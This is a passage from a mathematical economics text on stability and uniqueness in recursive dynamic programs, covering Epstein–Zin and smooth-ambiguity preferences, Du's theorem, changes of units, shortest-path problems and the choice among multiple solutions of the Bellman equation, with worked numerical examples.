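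The parameter β measures patience, and α determines the willingness to shift consumption over time. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, 1/(1 − α), is the percentage rise in the ratio of future to present consumption when future consumption becomes one percent cheaper. A 2015 meta-analysis by Havranek and colleagues suggests an average elasticity of about 0.5, which corresponds to α = −1. The third parameter, γ, matters only when the future is uncertain, and 1 − γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion.

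Suppose β = 0.5 and the controller consumes 1 today, and a fair coin toss then fixes consumption at 1 or 9 forever. In the table below, moving along a row or down a column changes one attitude at a time.

| | γ = 1, so m = 5 | γ = 0.5, so m = 4 | γ = −1, so m = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 2.62 | 2.25 | 1.37 |
| α = −1 | 1.67 | 1.60 | 1.29 |

If α = γ, raising both sides of the recursion to the power α gives v^α = (1 − β)c^α + β E[v^α]. This is ordinary discounted expected utility, in which a single parameter governs both risk aversion and intertemporal substitution.

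If α and γ differ, the controller cares when uncertainty resolves, even if it cannot act on the news. Suppose α = 0.5 and γ = −1, consumption is 1 today and tomorrow, and a fair coin toss decides whether it is 1 or 9 for ever after. If the toss takes place before tomorrow, tomorrow's value is 1 or 4, and the certainty equivalent m is 1.6. If it takes place a day later, tomorrow's value is certain to be 1.37, so m is also 1.37. The controller prefers the early toss, as does any controller with α > γ. Ren and Stachurski (2020), in *Dynamic Programming with Recursive Preferences*, call α > γ the most empirically relevant case.

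### Two places where contraction fails

The Kreps–Porteus rule can violate Blackwell's condition even with the additive time aggregator r + βm. In the first section's coin toss, with γ = 0.5, adding 7 to both outcomes raised m by 7.66. With β = 0.95, today's value then rises by 7.28, more than the 7 added to the future. The excess can be large when one outcome is close to zero. For a toss between 0.01 and 9, adding a small λ to both outcomes raises m by about 8λ. When γ is above 1, so the controller likes risk, m never rises by more than λ and the problem contracts.

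QuantEcon gives the failure of cash invariance as, in essence, the reason why Epstein–Zin operators often fail to contract. But the time aggregator can cause the same trouble without any risk. Take one state, one action, consumption 4 and α = β = 0.5. The policy operator is

Tv = (0.5 · √4 + 0.5 · √v)² = (1 + 0.5√v)².

With a single state, m equals v, which is cash-invariant. The slope of T is 0.25 + 0.5/√v, or 5.25 at v = 0.01, so T is not a contraction on the positive numbers. No iterate of T is a contraction there either, because the slope of every iterate is unbounded near zero.

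Iterating T nevertheless converges to v = 4 from every starting point. With w = √v, each application of T sends w to 1 + 0.5w, which halves the distance between w and 2, so w converges to 2. Starting at v = 0.01, the first four iterates are 1.10, 2.33, 3.11 and 3.54.

### Changing the units of value

The square root changed the units in which the problem measures value. To do the same in general, take two RDPs with the same states, actions and feasible correspondence. Let V contain all functions with values in a set M of numbers, and V̂ all functions with values in a set M̂. The two problems are topologically conjugate if some φ maps M one-to-one onto M̂, is continuous in both directions, and satisfies

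B(x, a, v) = φ⁻¹[B̂(x, a, φ∘v)],

where φ∘v applies φ to the value of each state. QuantEcon shows that one of two conjugate RDPs is globally stable exactly when the other is.

To see why, let Φ be the map from v to φ∘v. The definition gives T_σ = Φ⁻¹ T̂_σ Φ, and applying it k times gives

T_σ^k = Φ⁻¹ T̂_σ^k Φ,

because each inner Φ cancels the Φ⁻¹ next to it. So Φ turns fixed points of one operator into fixed points of the other, and since it is continuous in both directions, it also preserves convergence. The function φ may be decreasing. In that case the best action in the original problem minimizes B̂, but this does not matter for stability, which concerns only the policy operators.

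The aggregator √v from the earlier example has a globally stable operator on the positive numbers, although no power of that operator is a contraction. Stability follows from the substitution w = ln v, which turns the operator into w ↦ w/2, a contraction with modulus ½.

A whole class of Epstein–Zin problems yields to the same step. As α tends to 0, the elasticity of substitution tends to 1 and the aggregator tends to c^(1−β) m^β. Taking logarithms gives

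ln B = (1 − β) ln c + (β/γ) ln Σ exp(γ ln v(x′)) P(x, a, x′),

which is the risk-sensitive aggregator with θ = γ. It is a contraction with modulus β. QuantEcon calls the version with an arbitrary positive reward in place of c^(1−β) the multiplicative Kreps–Porteus RDP.

Conjugacy preserves convergence but not distances. An error bound for ln v limits the percentage error in v, while the error in v implied by a bound for √v depends on the size of v. In the one-state problem, where w = √v, an error of 0.01 in w near w = 2 is an error of about 0.04 in v.

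### Du's theorem

Not every problem has a convenient change of units that makes it a contraction. A theorem that Du proved in 1990 uses monotonicity and curvature instead. Let T be a monotone map from an order interval [v₁, v₂] into itself. If, for some δ > 0, either

- T is concave and Tv₁ ≥ v₁ + δ(v₂ − v₁), or
- T is convex and Tv₂ ≤ v₂ − δ(v₂ − v₁),

then T has exactly one fixed point in the interval, and its iterates converge to that point from every start.

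The theorem requires a strict push inwards at the lower end for concave maps and at the upper end for convex ones. A strict push at only the opposite end is not enough. For example, √v is concave on [0, 4] and maps 4 to 2, but it maps 0 to itself and has a second fixed point at 1. If a concave graph starts strictly above the diagonal, it can cross the diagonal only once, because it would have to bend upwards to meet it again.

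The proof in the concave case is short. Let lₖ = Tᵏv₁ and uₖ = Tᵏv₂, so that lₖ ≤ uₖ, and set sₖ = 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ. The claim is that

lₖ ≥ v₁ + sₖ(uₖ − v₁) for every k.

At k = 0 it reduces to v₁ ≥ v₁. If it holds at k, then monotonicity and concavity give

lₖ₊₁ ≥ T((1 − sₖ)v₁ + sₖuₖ) ≥ (1 − sₖ)Tv₁ + sₖuₖ₊₁.

Now Tv₁ is at least v₁ + δ(v₂ − v₁), and v₂ ≥ uₖ₊₁, so the right-hand side is at least v₁ + [sₖ + (1 − sₖ)δ](uₖ₊₁ − v₁). The bracket equals sₖ₊₁, which proves the claim. It follows that

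uₖ − lₖ ≤ (1 − δ)ᵏ(v₂ − v₁).

The sequence lₖ rises, uₖ falls, and the gap closes, so both have the same limit v̄. Since T is monotone and v̄ lies between lₖ and uₖ, Tv̄ lies between lₖ₊₁ and uₖ₊₁ for every k, so Tv̄ = v̄. The iterates from any other starting point stay between the two sequences and also converge to v̄. The convex case follows by reversing the order.

Let Tv = (1 + 0.5√v)² = 1 + √v + v/4 on [1, 9], which is increasing and concave. Since T1 = 2.25 and T9 = 6.25, T maps the interval into itself, and the condition at the lower end holds with δ = 1.25/8 ≈ 0.156. The theorem bounds the first four gaps between the iterates started at 1 and at 9 by 8, 6.75, 5.70 and 4.81, while the actual gaps are 8, 4, 2 and 1.

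### Convex and concave RDPs

The conditions carry over to RDPs one state and action at a time. An RDP with V = [v₁, v₂] is concave if B(x, a, v) is concave in v and, for some δ > 0,

B(x, a, v₁) ≥ v₁(x) + δ[v₂(x) − v₁(x)] for every state x and feasible action a.

An RDP is convex if B(x, a, v) is convex in v and B(x, a, v₂) ≤ v₂(x) − δ[v₂(x) − v₁(x)]. With finitely many states and actions, the condition involving δ can be replaced by the strict inequality B(x, a, v₁) > v₁(x) in the concave case, or B(x, a, v₂) < v₂(x) in the convex case. Every policy operator then meets Du's conditions, so convex and concave RDPs are globally stable and the stability theorem applies in full.

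The additive aggregator r + βm with the Kreps–Porteus rule and γ < 1, which violated Blackwell's condition above, is a concave RDP. The rule m is concave in v when γ ≤ 1. If rewards lie between r₁ > 0 and r₂, we can take the constants v₁ = r₁ and v₂ = r₂/(1 − β). When the future is worth v₁ for certain, today's value is at least r₁ + βr₁ > v₁. When it is worth v₂ for certain, today's value is at most r₂ + βv₂ = v₂. The aggregator therefore stays between v₁ and v₂.

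### Why Epstein–Zin problems are stable

For general α the aggregator mixes two nonlinear operations, one for time and one for risk. Let h = (1 − β)c^α and η = γ/α, and measure value in the units v^γ. The conjugate aggregator is

B̂(x, a, v) = {h(x, a) + β(Σ v(x′) P(x, a, x′))^(1/η)}^η.

The average over future states is now linear, and the remaining nonlinearity is the one-dimensional function t ↦ (h + βt^(1/η))^η. This function is increasing for every nonzero η, convex when η lies between 0 and 1, and concave otherwise, so B̂ is either convex or concave in v.

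It remains to find an interval. If the future is worth a constant q in every state, then m = q, and B(x, a, q) is a weighted CES average of c(x, a) and q, so it lies strictly between them. If q₁ is below the lowest consumption level and q₂ is above the highest, then B(x, a, q₁) > q₁ and B(x, a, q₂) < q₂ for every state and action. In the new units the interval has endpoints q₁^γ and q₂^γ (in reverse order if γ is negative), and the transformed aggregator moves both strictly inwards. The conjugate problem on this interval is therefore a convex or a concave RDP.

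Any positive function on a finite state space lies in such an interval, because q₁ can be arbitrarily small and q₂ arbitrarily large. Any two fixed points lie in a common interval, so they must be equal by Du's theorem. Every policy operator is therefore globally stable on all positive functions, and conjugacy implies the same for the original problem.

QuantEcon states the result for irreducible transition probabilities, meaning that under every policy each state can eventually lead to every other. It relies on a theorem that also covers state-dependent discount factors. When β is constant and below 1, the argument above does not require irreducibility.

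Taking logarithms gives a second proof and error bounds. In terms of ln v, the Kreps–Porteus rule becomes the entropic rule with θ = γ, which is cash-invariant. The time aggregator becomes y ↦ (1/α) ln(h + βe^(αy)), whose slope, βe^(αy)/(h + βe^(αy)), is always below 1 and is bounded away from 1 on any bounded interval. The policy operators are therefore contractions on such an interval when distance is measured in percentage terms. For the one-state problem on [1, 9], the largest slope is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. The modulus depends on the interval, and for α > 0 it approaches 1 as the upper end grows.

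### Maximizing a convex function, minimizing a concave one

Ren and Stachurski prove existence of an optimal policy, Bellman's principle and convergence of value function iteration for problems in which states and actions may be infinite. They cannot rely on having finitely many policies to solve the Bellman equation, so they apply Du's theorem to the Bellman operator itself, which must then be convex or concave. The maximum of convex functions is convex, but the maximum of concave functions need not be concave. Their theorem for maximization therefore requires a convex aggregator, and the one for minimization requires a concave aggregator.

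Changing the units to v^γ supplies the right pairing. If γ is negative, raising v lowers v^γ, and the controller who maximizes v minimizes v^γ. The three cases in their paper, rewritten with α and γ as above, are:

| Parameters | η = γ/α | Transformed aggregator | Transformed problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 < γ < α | between 0 and 1 | convex | maximize |
| γ < 0 < α | negative | concave | minimize |
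| γ < α < 0 | above 1 | concave | minimize |

All three have γ < α, so the controller prefers early resolution of uncertainty. If γ > α, this change of units always produces the wrong pairing. For example, if 0 < α < γ, then η > 1 and the aggregator to be maximized is concave. Finite problems do not need the right pairing, because the stability theorem puts no condition on the Bellman operator.

### Discounting that depends on the state

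Now let the discount factor be a positive function b(x), and let h(x) be positive too. For a fixed policy with irreducible transition matrix P, lifetime value solves

v = {h + b · m^α}^(1/α), with m = (Σ v(x′)^γ P(x, x′))^(1/γ).

Let A be the matrix with entries b(x)^η P(x, x′), and let ρ(A) be its spectral radius. The policy operator is globally stable on the positive functions if and only if ρ(A)^(1/η) < 1. If the condition fails, the operator has no positive fixed point. When b is a constant β, we have ρ(A) = β^η, and the condition reduces to β < 1. In an RDP, the condition must hold for every policy.

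Consider again the two states with discount factors 1.05 and 0.8, each of which follows with probability one half whatever the current state. The matrix has rank one, and the condition becomes

[½ · 1.05^η + ½ · 0.8^η]^(1/η) < 1.

The left-hand side is a power mean of the discount factors. To derive the condition, let z = m^α. Since v(x)^α = h(x) + b(x)z, z must equal the power mean, with exponent η, of h(x) + b(x)z over the two states. That mean always exceeds z times the power mean of b, so there is no solution if the power mean of b is 1 or more. If the power mean of b is below 1, the mean of h(x) + b(x)z is positive at z = 0 and below z when z is large, so it equals z somewhere in between.

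Expected utility has η = 1, so the mean is 0.925, as found earlier. The mean exceeds 1 once η is above about 13.7. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.8 and relative risk aversion of 6, α is −0.25, γ is −5 and η is 20. The mean is then 1.014, and the problem has no lifetime value. So a discount factor process can be admissible under expected utility but not for a more risk-averse controller with the same α, and checking the average discount factor will not reveal this.

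### Smooth ambiguity

The robust objectives of the previous section used the worst model in a set. Ju and Miao proposed a less extreme treatment in 2012 for asset pricing. The controller has several candidate models ω, each with its own transition probabilities P_ω, and assigns them probabilities μ(x, ω). The aggregator has the Epstein–Zin form, but m now takes two steps:

m_ω = (Σ v(x′)^γ P_ω(x, a, x′))^(1/γ), m = (Σ_ω μ(x, ω) m_ω^κ)^(1/κ).

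The first step evaluates risk within each model. The second evaluates uncertainty about which model is right, with κ setting the controller's attitude to that uncertainty. If κ = γ, the two steps reduce to one and the problem is an Epstein–Zin problem under the averaged probabilities. If κ < γ, the controller is averse to ambiguity.

Ju and Miao's calibration corresponds to α = 0.34, γ = −1 and κ = −7.86. Suppose the future is worth 1 or 9, and the chance of 9 is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability. With γ = −1, the future is worth 1.36 if the chance is 0.3 and 2.65 if it is 0.7. A controller with κ = −1 values it at 1.80, the same as if the chance of 9 were known to be 0.5. At κ = −7.86 the value falls to 1.49, much closer to the 1.36 of the worse model.

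The proof of stability adds one layer to the Epstein–Zin proof. Let κ < γ < 0 < α and transform values to v^κ. The first step becomes a Kreps–Porteus rule with exponent γ/κ, which is concave because γ/κ lies between 0 and 1. The average over models preserves concavity, and so does the final step, the function t ↦ (h + βt^(α/κ))^(κ/α), because κ/α is negative. The interval again runs from a constant below the lowest consumption level to a constant above the highest. Because κ is negative, the strict decrease at the top of this interval becomes the strict increase at the bottom of the transformed interval that Du's theorem requires. The transformed problem is therefore a concave RDP.

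Ju and Miao's paper treats consumption as exogenous, so it has no optimization problem to solve. Ren and Stachurski show that when a controller chooses consumption, an optimal policy exists and value function iteration converges to the value function. They also treat an elasticity of exactly 1, where taking logarithms gives two nested entropic rules.

### Shortest paths

Du's theorem also covers problems whose difficulty is a lack of discounting, such as that of the driver who pays tolls on the way to a destination d. In RDP form, the state x is the current place, Γ(x) is the set of places with a direct road from x, and

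B(x, x′, v) = toll(x, x′) + v(x′),

which the driver minimizes. If V contains all functions, some policies may have no lifetime value. Suppose there is a road from x to y with a toll of 2 and one back with a toll of 3. Under the policy that drives back and forth, v(x) = 2 + v(y) and v(y) = 3 + v(x), so v(x) = 5 + v(x), which is impossible. The RDP is not well-posed.

The earlier assumptions for this problem repair this: the only cycle is a free loop at d, and V = [0, C], where C(x) is the cost of the most expensive route from x. Suppose also that every road except the loop has a positive toll. The aggregator is affine in v, hence concave, so it only remains to check the lower end:

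B(x, x′, 0) = toll(x, x′) ≥ δ C(x).

We can take δ to be the smallest ratio toll(x, x′)/C(x) over all places other than d. At d both sides are zero, so a strict inequality cannot hold there. This is why the definition of a concave RDP multiplies δ by the width of the interval instead of requiring a strict inequality everywhere.

Suppose roads lead from x to y with a toll of 2, from y to d with a toll of 4, and from x straight to d with a toll of 7. Then C(y) = 4 and C(x) = 7, so δ = 2/7. The best route from x goes through y and costs 6.

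The eventual-contraction argument given earlier for this problem allows free roads, which the concavity argument does not. Both exclude two-way streets, and so most real maps. One remedy is to cap the total cost at some number K, as if a driver who never arrives paid K, and to use

B(x, x′, v) = min{toll(x, x′) + v(x′), K}

on the functions between 0 and K with v(d) = 0. The minimum of an affine function and a constant is concave, and at v = 0 the aggregator is at least δK for a small enough δ, provided that every road outside d has a positive toll. This is a concave RDP with any number of cycles. Driving back and forth for ever is now worth exactly K, and if K exceeds the cost of the cheapest route from every place, the value function gives the true shortest distances.

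### Discount factors above 1

People often prefer to get an unpleasant task over with, which suggests that they give a future cost more weight than a present one. In the network this means

B(x, x′, v) = toll(x, x′) + βv(x′) with β > 1,

where tolls now stand for effort. A discount factor of 1.5 corresponds to a discount rate of −1/3. Under the original assumptions for shortest paths, with C(x) now the largest discounted cost from x, nothing in the proof changes. The operator keeps [0, C] within itself, because a step from x to x′ followed by the most expensive route from x′ cannot cost more than the most expensive route from x. The lower end works as before.

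In the example, the worker can finish at once with an effort of 7, or do 2 today and 4 tomorrow. Splitting the task gives a total weighted effort of 2 + 4β, so the worker splits it if β is below 1.25 and finishes at once if β is higher. At β = 1.5, the total is 8 for splitting the task and 7 for finishing at once.

Costs stay finite because every route ends at d after a limited number of steps, so β multiplies them only a limited number of times. Suppose instead that the worker can postpone the task at no cost, which adds a loop at x. Under the policy of always waiting, v(x) = 1.5 v(x), whose only solution is 0, so never doing the task is the best policy judged by lifetime values alone. But waiting k periods and then finishing costs 7 · 1.5^k, which grows without limit. The policy operator for waiting moves every positive valuation further from its fixed point, so the problem is not globally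 stable.

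## When a policy has more than one lifetime value

The existence results so far apply to well-posed problems, in which every policy has exactly one lifetime value. Finite Markov decision processes with constant discounting are well-posed because a policy's value is a discounted sum of expected rewards, and the fixed-point equation restates that sum. With a general aggregator there is no such sum, so the equation is the only definition of value, and it may have several solutions.

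### Utility defined by an equation

The economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced the aggregator in 1960 to describe preferences over consumption paths. In his approach the utility of a path satisfies

U(c₀, c₁, c₂, …) = W(c₀, U(c₁, c₂, …)),

where W combines consumption today with the utility of everything after it. If W(c, v) = u(c) + βv, repeated substitution gives the sum of βᵗu(cₜ). Most other aggregators give no formula, and U is simply any function that solves the equation. Bloise and Vailakis (2018), in *Convex dynamic programming with (bounded) recursive utility*, use W(c, v) = √(c + βv) as an example. If consumption is zero in every period, utility must satisfy v² = βv, so it is either 0 or β, and the aggregator is consistent with both.

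In an RDP, the equation v = T_σ v corresponds to Koopmans's equation. A recursive utility is a rule that assigns to each policy σ one fixed point of T_σ. A well-posed RDP has only one recursive utility.

With the aggregator √v from the first section, V = [0, 1], and "continue" as the only action, the policy has two lifetime values, 0 and 1, which are the fixed points of √v. Both also solve the Bellman equation.

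Adding an action "stop", worth 0.25, changes the Bellman equation to v = max{√v, 0.25}. Its only solution is v = 1, since the right-hand side is 0.25 at v = 0 and 0.5 at v = 0.25. But always continuing is still worth either 0 or 1. If it is worth 1, it is the best policy, and if it is worth 0, stopping is the better of the two policies. So the Bellman equation has a unique solution, but this does not determine which policy the controller should choose.

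Suppose that continuing for ever is worth 0, while continuing for one, two, three or four periods and then stopping is worth 0.5, 0.71, 0.84 or 0.92 respectively. Each further delay raises the value towards 1 without reaching it. This controller therefore has no optimal plan, because stopping one period later is always better and never stopping is worth 0.

### Tarski's theorem and the source of multiple solutions

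Bloise, Le Van and Vailakis (2024), in *Do Not Blame Bellman*, study such problems without assuming well-posedness. They let V contain the functions between a lower and an upper bound, and require B to be monotone and to respect the bounds. The Knaster–Tarski theorem then gives the Bellman operator T a least and a greatest fixed point. As Sargent and Stachurski note in *Dynamic Programming* (2024), the theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but not that it is unique. For example, the identity map on an interval is monotone, and every point of the interval is a fixed point.

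If each set of actions is compact and B is suitably continuous, iterating T from the lower bound converges to the least solution, and iterating from the upper bound converges to the greatest. Every solution lies between the two sequences, so we can test numerically whether the solution is unique by checking whether they converge to the same limit. The sequences starting at 0 and 1 both tend to 1 with the option to stop, but stay constant without it.

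The paper's central claim is that the Bellman equation can have several solutions only if some policy has several recursive utilities. Let w be the greatest solution, u the least, and σ a policy that is greedy for w, so that T_σ w = w. Then T_σ u ≤ Tu = u, so the iterates of T_σ from u decrease and converge to a fixed point of T_σ that is no higher than u. If w is the only fixed point of T_σ, then w ≤ u, and the two solutions coincide.

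For finite problems, this result adds little to the theorem on bounded RDPs, but it goes further by also covering infinite sets of states and actions. The converse is false, because the problem with the option to stop has one Bellman solution and two recursive utilities.

Bloise and colleagues illustrate the multiplicity with a cake of size x, from which the controller eats z and leaves x − z:

B(x, z, v) = min{x, δz + v(x − z)}, with δ between 0 and 1.

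One solution is v(x) = δx, for which every choice of z is greedy. Another is v(x) = x, for which the only greedy choice is to eat nothing.

### The case for the greatest solution

When the Bellman equation has several solutions and every recursive utility is a legitimate objective, Bloise and colleagues recommend the greatest solution, w, mainly because it comes with an optimal policy. Here the value of a policy is the greatest fixed point of its operator. If σ is greedy for w, then w is a fixed point of T_σ, so the value of σ is at least w. No policy ρ has a value above w, because its value v_ρ satisfies v_ρ = T_ρ v_ρ ≤ Tv_ρ, and Tarski's theorem, applied to the functions above v_ρ, then gives a Bellman solution that is at least v_ρ. Since w is the greatest solution, v_ρ ≤ w.

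The least solution u has a weaker property. If each plan receives its least utility, u is the supremum over plans that may change from period to period, and there may be no fixed policy that attains it. In the example with the option to stop at 0.25, the supremum is 1, but the best fixed policy is worth 0.25. The greatest solution is upper semicontinuous, meaning that its value at a state is never below the limit of its values at nearby states, which helps guarantee that a best action exists. With infinitely many states, the least solution may not be upper semicontinuous.

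Bloise and Vailakis give a different reason for choosing the greatest solution. For concave aggregators, they add a small constant ε to B and show that the Bellman equation then has one solution, which tends to the greatest solution of the original problem as ε shrinks. For example, v = √v + 0.01 has only one solution, about 1.02. Subtracting 0.01 instead, and replacing negative results by 0, gives the solutions 0, about 0.0001 and about 0.98. The argument therefore needs a reason to add a constant rather than subtract one. Consumption often provides that reason, because it can be slightly above zero but not below it.

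Neither reason shows that the greatest utility is what the controller cares about. In the cake problem with δ = 0.9 and a cake of size 1, eating everything at once is worth 0.9. The value of never eating must satisfy v = min{1, v}, which every number from 0 to 1 solves. Keeping the cake for ever is optimal under the greatest utility, but only because that utility gives it the largest of these values, 1.

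In a companion paper, the same economists choose the least solution. Bloise, Le Van and Vailakis (2024), in *An approximation approach to dynamic programming with unbounded returns*, consider a saver with wealth x who consumes z and has (x − z)/δ in the next period:

B(x, z, v) = √(z + 1) − 1 + δv((x − z)/δ).

With δ = 0.9 and x = 30, the saver's best policy is to consume 3 per period forever, which yields utility 1 per period and a discounted sum of 10. But the function γx also solves the Bellman equation for every γ ≥ ½. The solution with γ = ½ gives wealth of 30 a value of 15, and its greedy policy is never to consume. These solutions have no greatest member because γ can be arbitrarily large.

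To select a solution in such problems, they cap the aggregator at some level, which makes it a contraction, and then raise the cap. The values converge to the least solution, here 10. No sequence of capped problems leads to the extra utilities, so they reject these as legitimate objectives and call the conflict with the other paper only apparent. Their argument depends heavily on this condition of legitimacy. With Epstein–Zin utility, a capped aggregator may still have more than one solution, so this test cannot determine which is legitimate.

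### Other ways to choose

We can also exclude unwanted solutions from V. In the savings problem, restricting V to functions that grow no faster than a multiple of √x is enough, because the discounted sum satisfies this bound and γx does not.

In the problem with the option to stop, restricting V can give always continuing either value. If V = (0, 1], always continuing is worth 1, the problem is globally stable, and the stability theorem applies. If V = [0, 1), always continuing is worth 0. This problem is also consistent and well-posed, but its Bellman equation has no solution in V, and upward stability fails because 0.25 ≤ √0.25 while 0.25 is above the fixed point 0. Dynamic programming therefore applies under only the first of these restrictions, which is a point in favour of 1 that does not depend on Bloise and colleagues' criterion.

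Another candidate is the limit of finite-horizon values, which Bich and colleagues used to define utility. If rewards are nonnegative and the value after the last period is 0, this limit is normally the least solution. It gives the intuitive answers of 0.9 for the cake and 10 for the saver. Bloise and colleagues concede that the least solution seems more natural for Epstein–Zin problems, where 0 is an obvious lower bound and an upper bound is harder to find. They still prefer the greatest solution, because an optimal policy may not exist under the least one.

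If the aggregator takes only nonpositive values, the two criteria agree. *Negative dynamic programming with non-additively time-separable objectives* (Montrucchio and Privileggi, 2024) shows that, in this case, finite-horizon utilities starting from 0 decrease to the greatest nonpositive solution of Koopmans's equation. One of its examples is Uzawa's aggregator (v − 1)e^(−u), in which the discount factor e^(−u) falls as current utility u rises and is above 1 when u is negative.

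They also give an example with ordinary discounting, where the controller moves from a number x to a number y and

B(x, y, v) = −½(y − mx)² + βv(y).

Moving to y = mx gives a reward of 0, so the value function is 0. With β = 0.5 and m = 2, however, −x² also solves the Bellman equation. Its greedy action is to stay at x, which gives a reward of −½x² per period and a discounted total of −x². This solution corresponds to a utility that assigns −∞ to the path that moves to y = 2x every period, which is consistent with the recursion because −∞ solves v = 0.5v.

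Montrucchio and Privileggi warn that the optimal value over n periods can converge, as n grows, to a limit strictly above the value function. If B is Lipschitz in v and the limit solves the Bellman equation, then the limit is the value function. They also prove that an optimal plan exists when the aggregator has enough curvature in states and actions, a condition the quadratic example doesn't meet.

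Finite-horizon values also depend on what "no future" means. Take Epstein–Zin preferences with α = −1, β = 0.5 and constant consumption 4. The policy operator is

Tv = 1/(0.125 + 0.5/v) = v/(0.5 + 0.125v),

which extends to v = 0 and has the fixed points 0 and 4. If the final future is worth 0, every earlier value is 0 as well. If one drops the term for the future from the last period, that period is worth 1/0.125 = 8, and going backwards gives 5.33, 4.57, 4.27 and so on, towards 4. Dropping the term is the same as letting the future be infinitely good. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2026), in *On the Bellman equation in recursive stochastic dynamic programming*, define finite-horizon utility in this second way, and so obtain the greatest solution when α is negative. *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* (2026) starts from the same upper bound, (1 −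 β)^(1/α) times consumption, to construct a greatest fixed point.

The strictest response is to require that each policy have a unique value. For Epstein–Zin utility, this excludes little. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Existence and Uniqueness of Recursive Utilities* (Borovička and Stachurski, 2017) shows that, for a given consumption process on a compact state space, if a positive continuous solution exists, it is unique and iteration converges to it from every positive continuous starting point. The value 0 in the last example does not count as a solution here because it is not positive.

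### Conditions that leave a single value

Bloise and colleagues give a test that applies directly to the Bellman operator. Let ṽ be one of its solutions, and suppose that

Tv − Tṽ ≤ D(v − ṽ) for every v in V,

where D is monotone and sublinear, which means that D(v + w) ≤ Dv + Dw and that D scales with positive constants. If the spectral radius of D is below 1, then ṽ is the greatest solution. To see why, apply the inequality to the greatest solution w. It gives w − ṽ ≤ D(w − ṽ), and hence w − ṽ ≤ Dⁿ(w − ṽ), which tends to 0. If the least solution passes the test, the solution is unique.

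For the square root, the solution 1 passes the test because √v − 1 ≤ ½(v − 1). The solution 0 fails because the slope of √v grows without bound as v approaches 0. There can therefore be more than one solution only if discounting fails near the smallest. The test's weakness, as its inventors acknowledge, is that one must find a suitable D separately for each model.

Three other sets of conditions are stated in terms of the problem's primitives. They compare as follows for Epstein–Zin preferences, with α for substitution over time and γ for risk, as in the previous section.

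| Source | Main requirement | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and Stachurski | in suitable units, a convex aggregator with a strict upper bound (maximizing) or a concave one with a strict lower bound (minimizing) | γ < α | γ > α |
| Bloise and Vailakis | concave aggregator, convex choices, a feasible plan with consumption bounded away from zero | α between 0 and 1 | α < 0, indivisible choices |
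| Jaśkiewicz and Nowak | current utility between two positive constants | all nonzero α and γ below 1 | utility that can reach zero when α < 0 |

These differences matter when there are infinitely many states or actions. For finite problems with positive consumption and a constant discount factor, the argument in the previous section covers every nonzero α and γ up to 1.

Ren and Stachurski use the strict bounds that define convex and concave RDPs, and their change of units works only when γ < α. They list Bellman's principle and the existence of an optimal policy as advances on Bloise and Vailakis.

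Bloise and Vailakis restrict α itself, not its relation to γ. Their method requires today's value to be positive whenever consumption is positive, even if the future is worth nothing. When α is negative, today's value is zero in that case, so the method doesn't apply. This excludes values that matter in practice, since Jaśkiewicz and Nowak cite estimates of α between −1 and −0.25.

A cake problem shows how a feasible plan can make the solution of the Bellman equation unique. Let B = c + min{v, 2 + 0.9v}, where c is the amount eaten and v is the value of the remainder. If the remainder keeps its size, the functions x, 2x and 20 + x all solve the Bellman equation. Now suppose uneaten cake grows by a factor of 1/0.95 each period, so the controller can eat 0.05x in every period forever. Since c is constant and positive under this plan, v = c + v is impossible, and the plan's value must solve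 v = c + 2 + 0.9v, whose only solution is 20 + 10c. The Bellman equation then has the single solution 20 + x for every x above 0. The optimal policy is to eat the whole cake at once, so the steady plan only has to be available, even if the controller never follows it.

Bloise and Vailakis require this kind of plan to exist from every nontrivial starting point, though the plan may take time to reach positive consumption. A saver whose labour income never falls below some positive amount always has such a plan.

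Jaśkiewicz and Nowak use the fact that, with a CES aggregator, a proportional fall in future value causes a smaller proportional fall in today's value, because current utility is unchanged. In symbols, T(tv) ≥ ψ(t)Tv for t between 0 and 1, with t < ψ(t) < 1. Maximization preserves this property, because if every action keeps at least the fraction ψ(t) of its value, so does the best one. It does not preserve concavity.

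Suppose all values lie between ε > 0 and M. Any starting function v₀ satisfies tv* ≤ v₀ ≤ v*/t with t = ε/M. Each application of T replaces t in these bounds with ψ(t), and repeated applications increase t to 1 in the limit, so the iterates converge to v*. In the earlier one-state problem with consumption 4 and α = β = 0.5, on the interval [1, 9], we can take √ψ(t) = 0.4 + 0.6√t. Starting from t = 1/9, three applications raise t to 0.73 and ten raise it to 0.99.

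The function ψ(t) = √t has the same property but has two fixed points on [0, 1], namely 0 and 1. The argument fails at 0 because no positive t satisfies t · 1 ≤ 0, which is why the lower bound on current utility matters.

The method covers the case α < 0 < γ, which neither Ren and Stachurski nor an earlier paper by Jaśkiewicz and Nowak had treated. It also works when the entropic rule replaces the Kreps–Porteus rule. The resulting policy is optimal even when compared with policies that depend on the whole history. Bloise and colleagues had to assume that each policy has only one value, but here the bounds on utility imply it.

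When α lies between 0 and 1, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak can relax the lower bound, requiring only that two rounds of value iteration from 0 give a value above some positive constant in every state. For example, a saver might get utility a/(a + 1) from consuming a and have wealth next period equal to a multiple of savings plus random income. With no wealth today, the saver consumes nothing and gets no current utility, but the chance of income tomorrow makes the value positive after the second round. The bound can't be relaxed this way when α is negative, because a single period of zero utility makes the whole lifetime value zero.

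## Infinite states and actions, unbounded rewards and uniqueness of the optimal policy

A contracting aggregator does not guarantee an optimal policy when there are infinitely many policies. For example, suppose there is one state, the actions are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and action n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n in every period. With β = 0.9, always choosing n has value 10(1 − 1/n), which is 5 for n = 2, 9 for n = 10 and 9.9 for n = 100. The supremum over all policies is 1/(1 − β) = 10, but no policy reaches it, even by switching between actions, because every reward is below 1.

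The aggregator 1 − 1/n + 0.9v has modulus 0.9. With a supremum in place of the maximum, the Bellman equation has the unique solution 10. But no greedy policy exists, because a larger n is better whatever v is, so Howard policy iteration cannot complete a single step. Finite problems always have greedy policies, and the proof of the stability theorem also used the finite number of policies to find a solution to the Bellman equation. Infinite problems need other ways to guarantee that greedy policies and a solution exist.

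One can settle for a nearly optimal strategy. *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (2023) calls a strategy ε-optimal if no other strategy beats it by more than ε from any starting state. In the example, always choosing n falls short of the supremum by 10/n, so always choosing n = 1,000 is 0.01-optimal.

### Greedy policies and measurability

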